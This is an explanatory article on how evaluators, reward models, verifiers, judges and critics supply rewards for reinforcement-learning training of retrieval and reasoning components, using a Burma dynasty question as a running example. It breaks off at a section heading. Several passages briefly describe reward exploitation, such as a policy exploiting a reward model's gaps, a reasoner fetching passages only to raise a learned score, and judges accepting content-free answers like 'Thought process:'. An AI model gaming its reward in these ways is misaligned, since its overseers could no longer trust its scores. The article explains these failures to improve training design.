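# Reward models for training retrieval and reasoning components with reinforcement learning

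## The retriever, the reasoner and the evaluator

A language model can answer questions from what it learned in training, but that knowledge stops at a certain date and leaves out private documents. The model often gives a fluent but wrong answer when asked about something it didn't learn. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and adds what it finds to the model's input. In a RAG system, the *retriever* is a model that selects documents in response to a query, and the *reasoner* is the language model that writes the queries, reads the documents and writes the answer.

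Engineers can train both the retriever and the reasoner by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a numerical score for each one, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored highly. The *evaluator* gives the scores. It can be a simple rule, a program that checks answers, another language model acting as a judge, or a *reward model*, which is a model trained, usually on human preferences, to score outputs.

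### One question, three facts

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, study how to train systems that search. One of their questions will serve as a running example: "Which dynasty did the father of Burma's 1171-1174 monarch belong to?" Answering it requires three facts: the monarch was Naratheinkha, his father was Narathu, and Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty.

Systems of this kind mostly find passages by *dense retrieval*. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns every passage in the collection into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a query arrives, the encoder turns that into a vector too. The retriever then scores each passage $d$ against the query $q$, commonly by the inner product

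$$s(q,d)=\sum_i q_i d_i,$$

and returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores. Huang and colleagues search a copy of Wikipedia cut into more than 29 million chunks of 100 words. Each chunk has a vector of 768 numbers, and $k$ is 3.

In one recorded attempt, the reasoner's first query was "Burma monarch 1171-1174 father king dynasty". The retriever returned passages titled Narathu, Naratheinkha and Saw Lu. The Naratheinkha passage contained his reign dates, which identify him as the monarch, and the Narathu passage contained the dynasty. Saw Lu was an earlier king, irrelevant to the question. None of the three passages established that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father.

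A system limited to one search would have to answer at this point. A *search agent*, meaning a reasoner that searches several times and reasons between searches, can search again. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent writes some reasoning about what is still missing, then a query, and the retriever's passages are added to the text the agent reads before its next turn. The loop ends when the agent writes an answer. For the Burma question, the obvious second query is "Who was the father of Naratheinkha?", which the agent can write because the first search returned the name.

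### Similar passages and useful passages

The Saw Lu passage presumably ranked high because it is about a Burmese king and the query contains "Burma", "king" and "dynasty", but it doesn't help. The Naratheinkha passage is less obviously unhelpful because it is about the right man, but it lacks the one link needed for the next reasoning step.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, built a set of tests around this second kind of failure. They point out that a semantic search always returns its top $k$ passages, even when the answer isn't in the index, so the search never signals a miss. Language models don't reliably detect one either. Chen and colleagues told twelve models to reply "unanswerable" whenever the documents lacked the answer, then gave them 300 questions with insufficient evidence. Depending on the model, they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3%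 of the questions. Qwen3-14B was one of the most careful, answering 40.7% of the insufficient cases, but it also refused 27.0% of the cases where the evidence was sufficient. All twelve models are small by the standards of late 2026 (at most 32 billion parameters), so the rates may not carry over to the strongest models.

What would a measure of usefulness look like? *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines the utility of a passage $d$ for a model $\mathcal{L}$ on a question $q$ as

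$$u(d;\mathcal{L},q)=\mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{L}(q,d))-\mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{L}(q,\emptyset)),$$

the accuracy of the model's answer with the passage minus its accuracy with no passage at all. On this definition usefulness depends on the reader. A passage giving Narathu's dynasty has zero utility for a model that already answers the question correctly from memory. The formula also tests one passage at a time, which fits the Burma question badly: a passage naming Naratheinkha's father may change nothing alone and yet complete the chain once the other two are in place.

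A passage's similarity to a query can be computed from the two texts alone, but measuring its usefulness requires the reasoner to read it and answer, and in a multi-step search the effect may appear only several turns later. Labels are also scarce. Liu and colleagues note that question-answering datasets contain correct answers to users' questions but not to the intermediate queries an agent writes. The main reason to train with reward is that reinforcement learning can use a grade on the outcome, so nobody has to mark the right documents beforehand.

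### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from general reinforcement learning, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions. At each step the learner is in a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (possibly zero) and arrives in a new state. The *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of each action $a$ given the state $s$, and it is what training changes. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*, also known as a trajectory or an episode. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some step onwards,

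$$G_t=R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^2R_{t+3}+\cdots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the only reward is a 1 that arrives as the third term, the return is 0.81 with $\gamma=0.9$ and 1 with $\gamma=1$.

For a language model, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) defines the state as the input plus all the text generated so far, and the action as the next token, a word or piece of a word. The reward is zero until the response is complete, and $\gamma$ is 1, so every token in a response has the final score as its return. In the Burma rollout, a good first query and a pointless remark after it would both have a return of 1 if the answer were correct.

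One can also count the entire response as a single action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes ordinary chat training this way, where a rollout is one prompt and one response. In a search agent, the retriever inserts text that the reasoner did not write and that changes what the reasoner should do next, so it is more natural to treat each stretch of text ending in a query or the answer as one action.

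The retriever's actions are of another kind. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG* (2026) an action is a ranked list of $k$ documents from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, which makes

$$|\mathcal{A}|=\frac{|\mathcal{D}|!}{(|\mathcal{D}|-k)!}$$

possible actions. With 29 million chunks and $k=3$ that is about $2.4\times10^{22}$ lists, so trying them all is out of the question.

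The paper includes the search history in the retriever's state to avoid *state aliasing*, where different situations are treated as the same state. The retriever's original training used only the current query. Suppose two rollouts both reach the query "father of Naratheinkha" and get the same three documents. In one, the reasoner already has the passage on Narathu's dynasty and answers correctly. In the other, it lacks that passage and fails. If the state is only the query, the same action in the same state earns 1 in the first rollout and 0 in the second, so the retriever gets a noisy training signal.

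| | Reasoner | Retriever |
|---|---|---|
| State | the question and all text so far, including retrieved passages | the current query, preferably with the search history |
| Action | text: reasoning, a query or the answer | a ranked list of $k$ documents |
| Environment | the retriever and its collection | the reasoner, which reads the list and continues |
| Typical reward | a score for the final answer | a score for the final answer |

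While one component trains, the other usually counts as part of the environment. Liu and colleagues, for instance, keep the retriever fixed while they train their search agent with reinforcement learning.

### Two meanings of "critic"

Papers on this subject use the word "critic" for two different things. Sometimes it means the evaluator, which grants the reward. In the older usage, from a family of algorithms known as actor-critic methods, it means a *value network*, which predicts how much reward is still to come and grants none. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the critic in this older sense, as a function of the prompt and the text so far. Writing $s$ for those two together and $G_t$ for the return, as above, the definition comes to

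$$V(s)\approx\mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t\mid s\,].$$

It is the average return from this point on under the current policy. The table below shows one successful attempt at the Burma question, with invented forecasts and an evaluator that checks only the final answer.

| Point in the rollout | Value network's forecast | Evaluator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.40 | 0 |
| First search returns Narathu, Naratheinkha, Saw Lu | 0.55 | 0 |
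| Second search returns the missing link to the father | 0.90 | 0 |
| Answer: "Pagan dynasty" | none needed | 1 |

The 0.55 means that about 55 of a hundred rollouts continuing from that point would end in a correct answer. The training algorithm compares such forecasts with the actual outcomes to determine whether an action did better than expected. The difference between the outcome and the forecast is the *advantage*.

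Some evaluators are easy to confuse with a value network because they also produce numbers in mid-rollout. A reward for an intermediate step is called a *process reward*, and a reward for the final answer is called an *outcome reward*. One of the process rewards that Huang and colleagues test is the share of the required facts retrieved so far, which is 0.67 on the first Burma search (two facts out of three). A value network could also output 0.67 at that moment, but its number would be a forecast of success and would not count toward the policy's reward.

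*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* keeps the reward model fixed during training so that the policy has a stationary target, but updates the value network after every batch of rollouts because expected return changes as the policy changes. If the value network were frozen by mistake, it could keep predicting a return of 0.40 for a policy that now succeeds 80% of the time, and even mediocre rollouts would look better than expected.

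Using the value network as the evaluator does more damage. If it has learned that rollouts containing the Narathu passage tend to succeed, and its forecast is used as the reward, the reasoner learns to fetch that passage whether or not it then answers correctly. If the network also goes on to train on rewards it produced itself, training no longer uses the correct answer at all.

Papers describe some algorithms as "critic-free", including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO replaces the value network with the average reward of several rollouts on the same question, but it still needs an evaluator to provide those rewards.

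### RLHF and verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method through which reward models became widely known. Lambert sets it out in three steps:

1. Train a language model on demonstrations, meaning example prompts with good responses, until it follows instructions.
2. Collect human judgements about which of two or more responses is better, and train a reward model to predict them.
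3. Let the language model generate responses to new prompts, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely.

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the third and final step. That step normally includes a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before the step began. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy can learn to exploit the difference.

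Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the last two steps with one. The model generates answers to questions with known answers, a program checks them, and training reinforces the ones that pass. RLVR normally starts from a model that already follows instructions. No one has to collect preferences or train a reward model, but the method works only where a program can check the answers.

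The Burma question suits RLVR because a program can compare the model's answer with the stored answer, "Pagan dynasty". Huang et al. and Liu et al. both train their search agents with RLVR. RLHF would be a better fit if the user had asked for a readable account of Narathu's reign, which has no single correct wording.

### Exact match and F1

Two simple rules do most of the checking in question answering. Both begin by normalising the text, which usually means lowercasing it and removing punctuation and articles. *Exact match* (EM) is then 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

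$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the only reference is "Pagan dynasty", two of the four words in the answer "the Pagan dynasty of Burma" match it, excluding the article. This gives $P=2/4$, $R=2/2$ and $F_1=2(0.5)(1)/1.5\approx0.67$. The exact match score is 0.

| Answer | Correct? | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pagan dynasty | yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| The Pagan dynasty of Burma | yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| Bagan dynasty (another spelling) | yes | 0 | 0.50 |
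| Konbaung dynasty | no | 0 | 0.50 |
| His father was Narathu, of the Pagan dynasty | yes | 0 | 0.44 |

F1 scores the wrong dynasty higher than the correct full sentence because the wrong answer is short and includes the word "dynasty". Datasets reduce the spelling problem by listing aliases for each answer, and Huang and colleagues prompt for the answer without detailed explanation. The choice of rule still affects the score. Their baseline agent averages 39.22% on exact match and 51.25% on F1 for the same answers to seven benchmarks. As a training reward, exact match is stricter because it gives no credit for near misses. Liu and colleagues train on exact match, and Huang and colleagues train on F1.

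Neither rule takes the retrieved passages into account. In the Burma question, Naratheinkha and his father both belonged to the Pagan dynasty, so a reasoner that skipped the father and gave Naratheinkha's own dynasty would get full marks. So would one that ignored the passages and answered from memory. Chen and colleagues object to answer-based rewards because training can reward a remembered answer as though the evidence had supported it.

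## The models and rules that supply the reward

Exact match and F1 need no training, but they require a stored reference answer and score only the final answer. Other evaluators avoid one or both of these limits.

| Evaluator | What it reads | Training labels | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rule | answer and reference | none | 0 or 1, or partial credit |
| Execution check | program or formal proof, plus tests | none | pass or fail |
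| Preference reward model | prompt and response | which of two responses someone preferred | any number |
| Outcome verifier | question and solution | right or wrong final answer | probability of being correct |
| Process reward model | question and the steps so far | right or wrong, step by step | a score per step |
| Judge | question, one or more responses, sometimes a reference | none, or grades from people or a stronger model | reasoning, then a grade |
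| Judge with a rubric | response and a list of criteria | as for a judge | share of the criteria met |

All of them make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of evaluator errors in RLVR and sort the errors by direction. A *false positive* is a reward for a wrong response, and a *false negative* is a missing reward for a right one. If $r^*$ is the reward the designer intended and $\tilde r$ the reward the evaluator paid, the two rates are

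$$\rho^+=P(\tilde r=1\mid r^*=0),\qquad \rho^-=P(\tilde r=0\mid r^*=1).$$

Exact match produces a false negative when it gives "Bagan dynasty" a 0. When a reasoner skips the father and reports Naratheinkha's own dynasty, its reward is correct if the designer wants only a right answer, but a false positive if the designer also wants sound reasoning.

### Rules and execution checks

A rule for mathematics extracts the final answer, normalises it and compares it with the reference. The better programs, such as math-verify, compare the two as expressions rather than strings, so that "1/2" can match "0.5". The share of correct answers they accept depends heavily on their settings. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested four configurations of widely used checkers on mathematically identical rewrites of the reference answer. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%.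 Another audit examined 226,000 responses that rules had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct, usually in a different language, format or notation.

Execution checks run the response. A program has to pass unit tests, and a formal proof has to pass a proof checker such as Lean. These checks don't require a reference answer, but tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, so wrong programs can pass. On MBPP, a set of small programming tasks, 15.30% of the samples from a base model passed the original tests but failed an extended set, although inspection showed that only about half of such programs were wrong. Lean can verify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

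### Preference reward models

A preference reward model handles tasks without a reference answer, such as writing the readable account of Narathu's reign. In the usual construction, which Lambert describes, engineers add a small linear layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the last token into one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe ignores the outputs at all earlier tokens.

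The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person, or a carefully prompted language model, marks one as chosen ($y_c$) and the other as rejected ($y_r$). The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference,

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

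$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the model scores two accounts of the reign at 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model gives the first account a probability of $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$ of being preferred. If the annotator preferred the first account, the loss is $-\log0.73\approx0.31$. If the annotator preferred the second, which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss is about 1.31. Training then moves the scores towards the annotator's choice in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave that choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

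The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the loss never compares responses to different prompts.

Some variants use more of the information annotators provide. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfit when they were shuffled into the data as independent examples. OpenAI therefore averaged the loss over all pairs from the same prompt. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference when annotators strongly preferred one response. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

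The resulting score predicts what annotators would prefer, so it reflects any biases they had. It also depends on what they could see. If the pairs contain only questions and answers, the loss doesn't train the model to compare an answer with the passages used to produce it.

### Outcome verifiers

When questions have a right answer, a model can learn to judge correctness directly. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems, and trained a verifier to judge whether a solution was correct. For each test problem, they generated many candidate solutions and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. They used the verifier's score to choose between finished solutions, but it can also serve as a reward.

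Their verifier makes a prediction after every token. In the form that later became standard, each solution has a label $z$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and every one of the $T$ tokens gets that label. With $p_t$ as the predicted probability of a correct answer at token $t$, the loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{outcome}}=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[z\log p_t+(1-z)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

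A prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the solution is right and 1.61 if it is wrong. Training doesn't need pairs of solutions, since each solution has its own label. Labelling the training solutions requires reference answers, but the trained verifier, unlike a matching rule, works without them.

An outcome verifier and a value network both predict success at every token, but Lambert explains that the verifier learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions and doesn't change with the policy.

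The labels are flawed because a solution that contains a mistake but reaches the right answer by luck gets a 1 on every token, including the tokens of the mistake.

### Process reward models

Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, dealt with lucky answers by having people check every step of a solution. A model trained on such labels is a *process reward model*. If $y_i$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and $p_i$ is the model's probability that step $i$ is correct, the loss over $K$ steps is

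$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{process}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

Scoring a whole solution with one number requires combining its step scores. Three steps scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.73 and a minimum of 0.4, so the choice of method affects how much a single bad step lowers the solution's score.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports a gain of about 8% from using step labels instead of outcome labels, and notes that collecting step labels takes significant labour. Human labellers also make mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the dataset from that project, are wrong.

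*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model, the completer, continues the solution several times from the end of step $t$, and the label is the success rate,

$$c_t=\frac{\text{continuations that reach the reference answer}}{\text{all continuations from step }t}.$$

If a completer continued the Burma rollout eight times after the first search and six continuations answered "Pagan dynasty", that search would get a score of 0.75. When the completer is the policy itself, this score estimates the same quantity that a value network predicts.

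However, a wrong step can still lead to the right answer. If the reasoner skips the father and looks up Naratheinkha's own dynasty, most continuations will still answer "Pagan dynasty", and the faulty step gets a label close to 1. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise in these labels to the completer's own mistakes. A model trained on these labels learns to predict the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer from a given step.

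Step labels based on sampled continuations can be very noisy. *SCAN* labels a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds. With eight continuations, a faulty step from which the completing model succeeds 10% of the time would be labeled correct with probability $1-0.9^8\approx0.57$. A sound step in a problem so hard that the model succeeds only 5% of the time would be labeled incorrect with probability $0.95^8\approx0.66$.

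Sampling from every step also takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find only the first error. If no continuation from the middle step succeeds, the error very probably lies in the first half, so the search continues there. Sixteen steps need about four rounds of sampling instead of sixteen. PRIME, a method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), uses no step labels and derives step rewards from a model trained on outcomes. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets step labels from the Lean proof checker and uses them to train a verifier that reads only ordinary prose.

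Most of this work concerns mathematics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that even there, process reward models typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

### Judges that reason before grading

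A prompted language model can grade without special training. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt for comparing two chat responses. It instructs the judge to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie, ignoring the order and length of the responses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RM-R1*, trained reward models to reason at length before grading and found that this improved the models' performance.

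Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested how well such a judge works as the reward in training. They call the method RLLM, reinforcement learning with a language model as reward model. It has two stages:

1. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 responses to each of a set of mathematics problems, and a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked each response correct or incorrect. Qwen3-32B then learned to judge from 18,774 of these examples. It wrote out its reasoning and a score, and GRPO rewarded it with 1 when the score matched the larger model's mark.
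2. The trained judge scored new responses from Qwen3-1.7B, and those scores were the reward for training it. The judge's written reasoning played no part in the update.

The second stage used 3,000 training problems whose answers math-verify could not reliably check. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics competitions after this stage.

| Reward for training Qwen3-1.7B | Reference answer given? | Accuracy (%) |
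|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 35.20 |
| Best of three preference reward models (7B) | no | 36.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as its own judge | no | 38.84 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, prompted only | no | 41.88 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, trained | no | 43.41 |
| math-verify | yes | 35.67 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, trained | yes | 43.24 |

The comparison favours the judge in two ways. First, the judge was larger than the preference reward models and had been trained on this policy's responses, whereas they were used off the shelf. Size can't be the entire explanation, because the 1.7B judge also beat them, but an 8B Llama judge reached only 35.67%. Second, the problems were selected because the rule handles them badly, and the judge led the rule by 7.6 points on them. On problems the rule can check, training with math-verify reached 39.63% and training with the judge and reference answers reached 40.87%,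 a lead of 1.2 points.

Judges can also compare responses, but this takes more judgements than grading each one separately. Judges tend to be sensitive to which response comes first, so Aggarwal and colleagues run each comparison in both orders. For eight rollouts, this means 56 judgements to compare all pairs, or 14 to compare seven of them with one randomly chosen rollout. Grading each rollout separately takes eight.

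### Rubrics

A *rubric* breaks a vague question, such as "Is this a good account of Narathu's reign?", into criteria that a judge can mark one at a time. For this question, the criteria could be that the account names the dynasty, gives the dates of the reign, and cites a passage for each claim. The reward is the share of criteria met, often weighted.

The judge can still mark a criterion wrongly. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison of one weak judge's marks with those of a panel of frontier models. On medical rubrics, the judge credited 10.3% of the criteria that a response had missed and rejected 6.8% of those it had met. For science rubrics, the two rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. With 19.8% false positives, a response that met none of five science criteria would still earn about one point on average.

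The rubric can also be wrong, and a better judge won't fix it. If the list above doesn't include accuracy, a judge that makes no errors can still give full marks to an account with invented battles. In one study in the survey, policies scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when trained on rubrics written without a reference answer, and 35.9 when trained on rubrics written with one.

### Critics that write feedback

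A score of 0 doesn't identify what went wrong in a response. Some systems therefore add a model that writes comments on the response, which the reasoner receives as input text and uses to revise it. This model is also called a *critic*, in another sense of the word, and is itself a policy that needs a reward.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, studied how to supply that reward. In their set-up an actor answers a question, the critic writes a verdict and some advice, and the actor answers again. The actor stays fixed while the critic trains. The natural idea is to pay the critic according to the actor's revision, and *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already done this for code by running the revised programs. Xi and colleagues tried three versions on GSM8K:

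| Reward to the critic | wrong → right | right → right | right → wrong | wrong → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the revision | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bonus for corrections | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative, so it preserved right answers but corrected few wrong ones. The third made it aggressive, so it corrected more wrong answers but also made more right ones wrong. The reward values in the table may explain the difference. When the first answer is right, each of the first two rewards is 1 higher if the critic keeps it right than if it makes it wrong, so they give the critic the same incentive. Under the third reward, that difference is only 0.2, while correcting a wrong answer still adds 1.

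No entry in the table depends on the critic's verdict, so a critic could call a right answer wrong and still receive the full reward if the actor ignored the verdict. In the experiments, each of the three rewards made the critic better at judging either right answers or wrong answers, and worse at judging the other kind.

Xi and colleagues' remedy was to pay for the verdict directly. In the first stage the critic earns 1 when its verdict on the original answer $y$ is correct, and nothing else counts except a KL penalty. In the second stage the reward is

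$$r=r_{\text{refine}}+0.2\,r_{\text{dis}},$$

where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is the correctness of the revision and $r_{\text{dis}}$ the correctness of the verdict, again with a KL penalty, now for moving away from the first-stage critic. With Qwen2.5-7B as both actor and critic, accuracy on MATH was 45.74% without a critic, 53.86% with a critic rewarded only through revisions, and 58.40% with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic's verdicts were right 85.20% of the time, against 71.42%. Dropping the verdict reward and the KL penalty from the second stage cost the smaller Qwen2.5-3B 1.3 points on MATH and 3.2 on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test. The whole method needs known answers for training, though not afterwards.

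In *CRITIC-R1*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a critic for retrieval-augmented answers. It outputs a verdict (correct, incorrect or unsure), the location of the error, the reason for it and a suggested fix. For the Burma question after one search, a useful critique would locate the error in the evidence, give the reason (no passage names Naratheinkha's father) and suggest searching for him.

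A stronger language model annotated each complete rollout several times, and agreement among its annotations determined the reference verdict. Training again has two stages. The first rewards the right format and a correct verdict, penalizes false alarms more heavily, and allows the answer "unsure". The second adds rewards for the error's location, reason and fix, but only if the verdict is correct, so a plausible explanation of a non-existent error is not rewarded.

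Xiao and colleagues applied the critic to the answers of Search-R1, a search agent. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the untrained critic had a harmful-edit rate of 23.1% and a correction rate of 2.6%. After the first training stage, these rates fell to 0.9% and 0.6% because the critic had mostly learned to leave answers alone. After both stages, the harmful-edit rate was 1.8% and the correction rate was 28.2%. Overall accuracy rose much less, from 48.6% to 50.6%, so those rates presumably describe a narrower set of answers. The average gain over five benchmarks was 3.0 points. With the untrained critic, HotpotQA accuracy fell to 46.8%, below Search-R1's accuracy without a critic.

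### Measured error rates

The clearest comparison in Gupta and Joshi's survey is a study that ran both a rule and a language-model verifier on MATH-500, a sample of 500 competition problems.

| Evaluator and test | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, MATH-500 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6 | 16.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on solutions with artificial errors | 2.0 | 39.2 |
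| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Weak judge, science rubrics | 19.8 | 4.4 |

Only the first two rows share a test, so the others show the direction of the errors better than their relative size.

The effect of these rates on training depends on how often the policy is right. If half of 1,000 rollouts are correct, the rule rewards 448 correct rollouts and no wrong ones. The language-model verifier rewards 419 correct ones and 168 wrong ones, so 29% of its rewards go to wrong answers. If only 100 rollouts are correct, as might happen on hard questions, the verifier rewards 84 correct ones and 302 wrong ones, so 78% of its rewards go to wrong answers. This assumes that the rates stay the same on harder questions, which is probably optimistic.

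Rules err mostly by rejecting right answers, because a right answer can take many forms and only some of them match the reference. A wrong answer seldom matches by accident. The survey reports that the average recall of rules, the share of right answers they accept, is 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. Answers to retrieval questions are often names and phrases, which are more like the science answers than the mathematical ones.

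A judge can recognise "Bagan dynasty" as right, but the same flexibility leads it to accept wrong answers that look reasonable. Judges sometimes accept responses with no content. When researchers submitted single symbols or stock openings such as "Thought process:", Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These models are all at least two years old, but the survey also reports that larger judges were not reliably safer.

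The exceptions led Gupta and Joshi to conclude that the direction of error depends more on what the evaluator checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model. Unit tests are rules, but they tend to accept wrong programs because they test only a sample of a program's behaviour. When language models wrote the tests for software repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected even the reference repair. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM wrongly rejects far more answers than it wrongly accepts. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, found a similar split among models on about 4,000 science and mathematics questions. Specialised verifiers were accurate but missed unusual phrasings of right answers, while general-purpose judges accepted more of the right answers but had unstable precision.

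General-purpose judges do better when they have a reference answer and are strong enough to use it. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, and had people decide. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the people in 95.24% of the cases, and 97.18% of the answers it accepted were right. math-verify agreed with them in only 5.95%, but that figure reflects the selection of cases, which included only its disagreements with o3.

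A verifier's measured error rate holds only for the responses in the test. One verifier that worked without reference answers accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a weak generator and 83% of those from a strong one.

### What an evaluator of retrieval has to judge

Nearly all of these measurements come from mathematics and code, where the response contains everything the evaluator needs. In a search rollout, an evaluator might also have to answer four separate questions about the evidence.

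| Question | What the evaluator must read | Burma example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: does this passage bear on the question? | question and one passage | the Saw Lu passage |
| Sufficiency: do the passages together contain everything needed? | question and all passages | the first search, which lacks the link to the father |
| Support: does the answer follow from the passages? | question, answer and all passages | "Pagan dynasty", given after the first search only |
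| Correctness: is the answer true? | answer and a reference | "Konbaung dynasty" |

A rollout can pass some of these checks and fail others. The answer "Pagan dynasty" after one search is correct but unsupported. If the collection contained a mistaken passage placing Narathu in the Konbaung dynasty, the answer "Konbaung dynasty" would be supported but false. Passages can also be sufficient even if the reasoner misreads them, in which case only the retriever deserves credit. An evaluator that checks only the final answer gives both components the same score.

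*PRO-Step* (2026) argues that checking a step in a search rollout takes more than the logical check used in mathematics, because the step mixes reasoning with retrieved text. It trains a process reward model that writes out a rationale and assesses both whether the step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it.

Programs can check correctness when the dataset has a reference answer, and sufficiency when it lists the required facts. Huang and colleagues, for example, use the share of these facts as a process reward. Few datasets have such lists, and support depends on what the reasoner wrote, so a language model usually judges sufficiency and support.

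## How a reward becomes an update

An evaluator scores a whole rollout with one number, which training must use to make a small change to each of the model's billions of parameters. Training can't find these changes by differentiating the reward directly, because neither an exact-match check nor a search engine is a smooth function of the parameters. The *policy gradient* avoids this problem by adjusting the probabilities of the actions the policy took.

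### The policy gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of a rollout $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. Training tries to maximise the average reward,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau).$$

Changing $\theta$ changes how likely each rollout is, but not what the evaluator pays for it. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient is

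$$\nabla J=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

This is an average over the policy's own rollouts, so engineers can estimate it by running the policy and averaging.

The probability of a rollout is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each result, such as the passages a search returns. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero, which leaves

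$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action $a_t$ more likely. The REINFORCE algorithm consists only of sampling rollouts and making every action in each one more likely, in proportion to that rollout's reward. It works with any evaluator because it needs only a number as the reward.

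### Why subtracting a baseline helps

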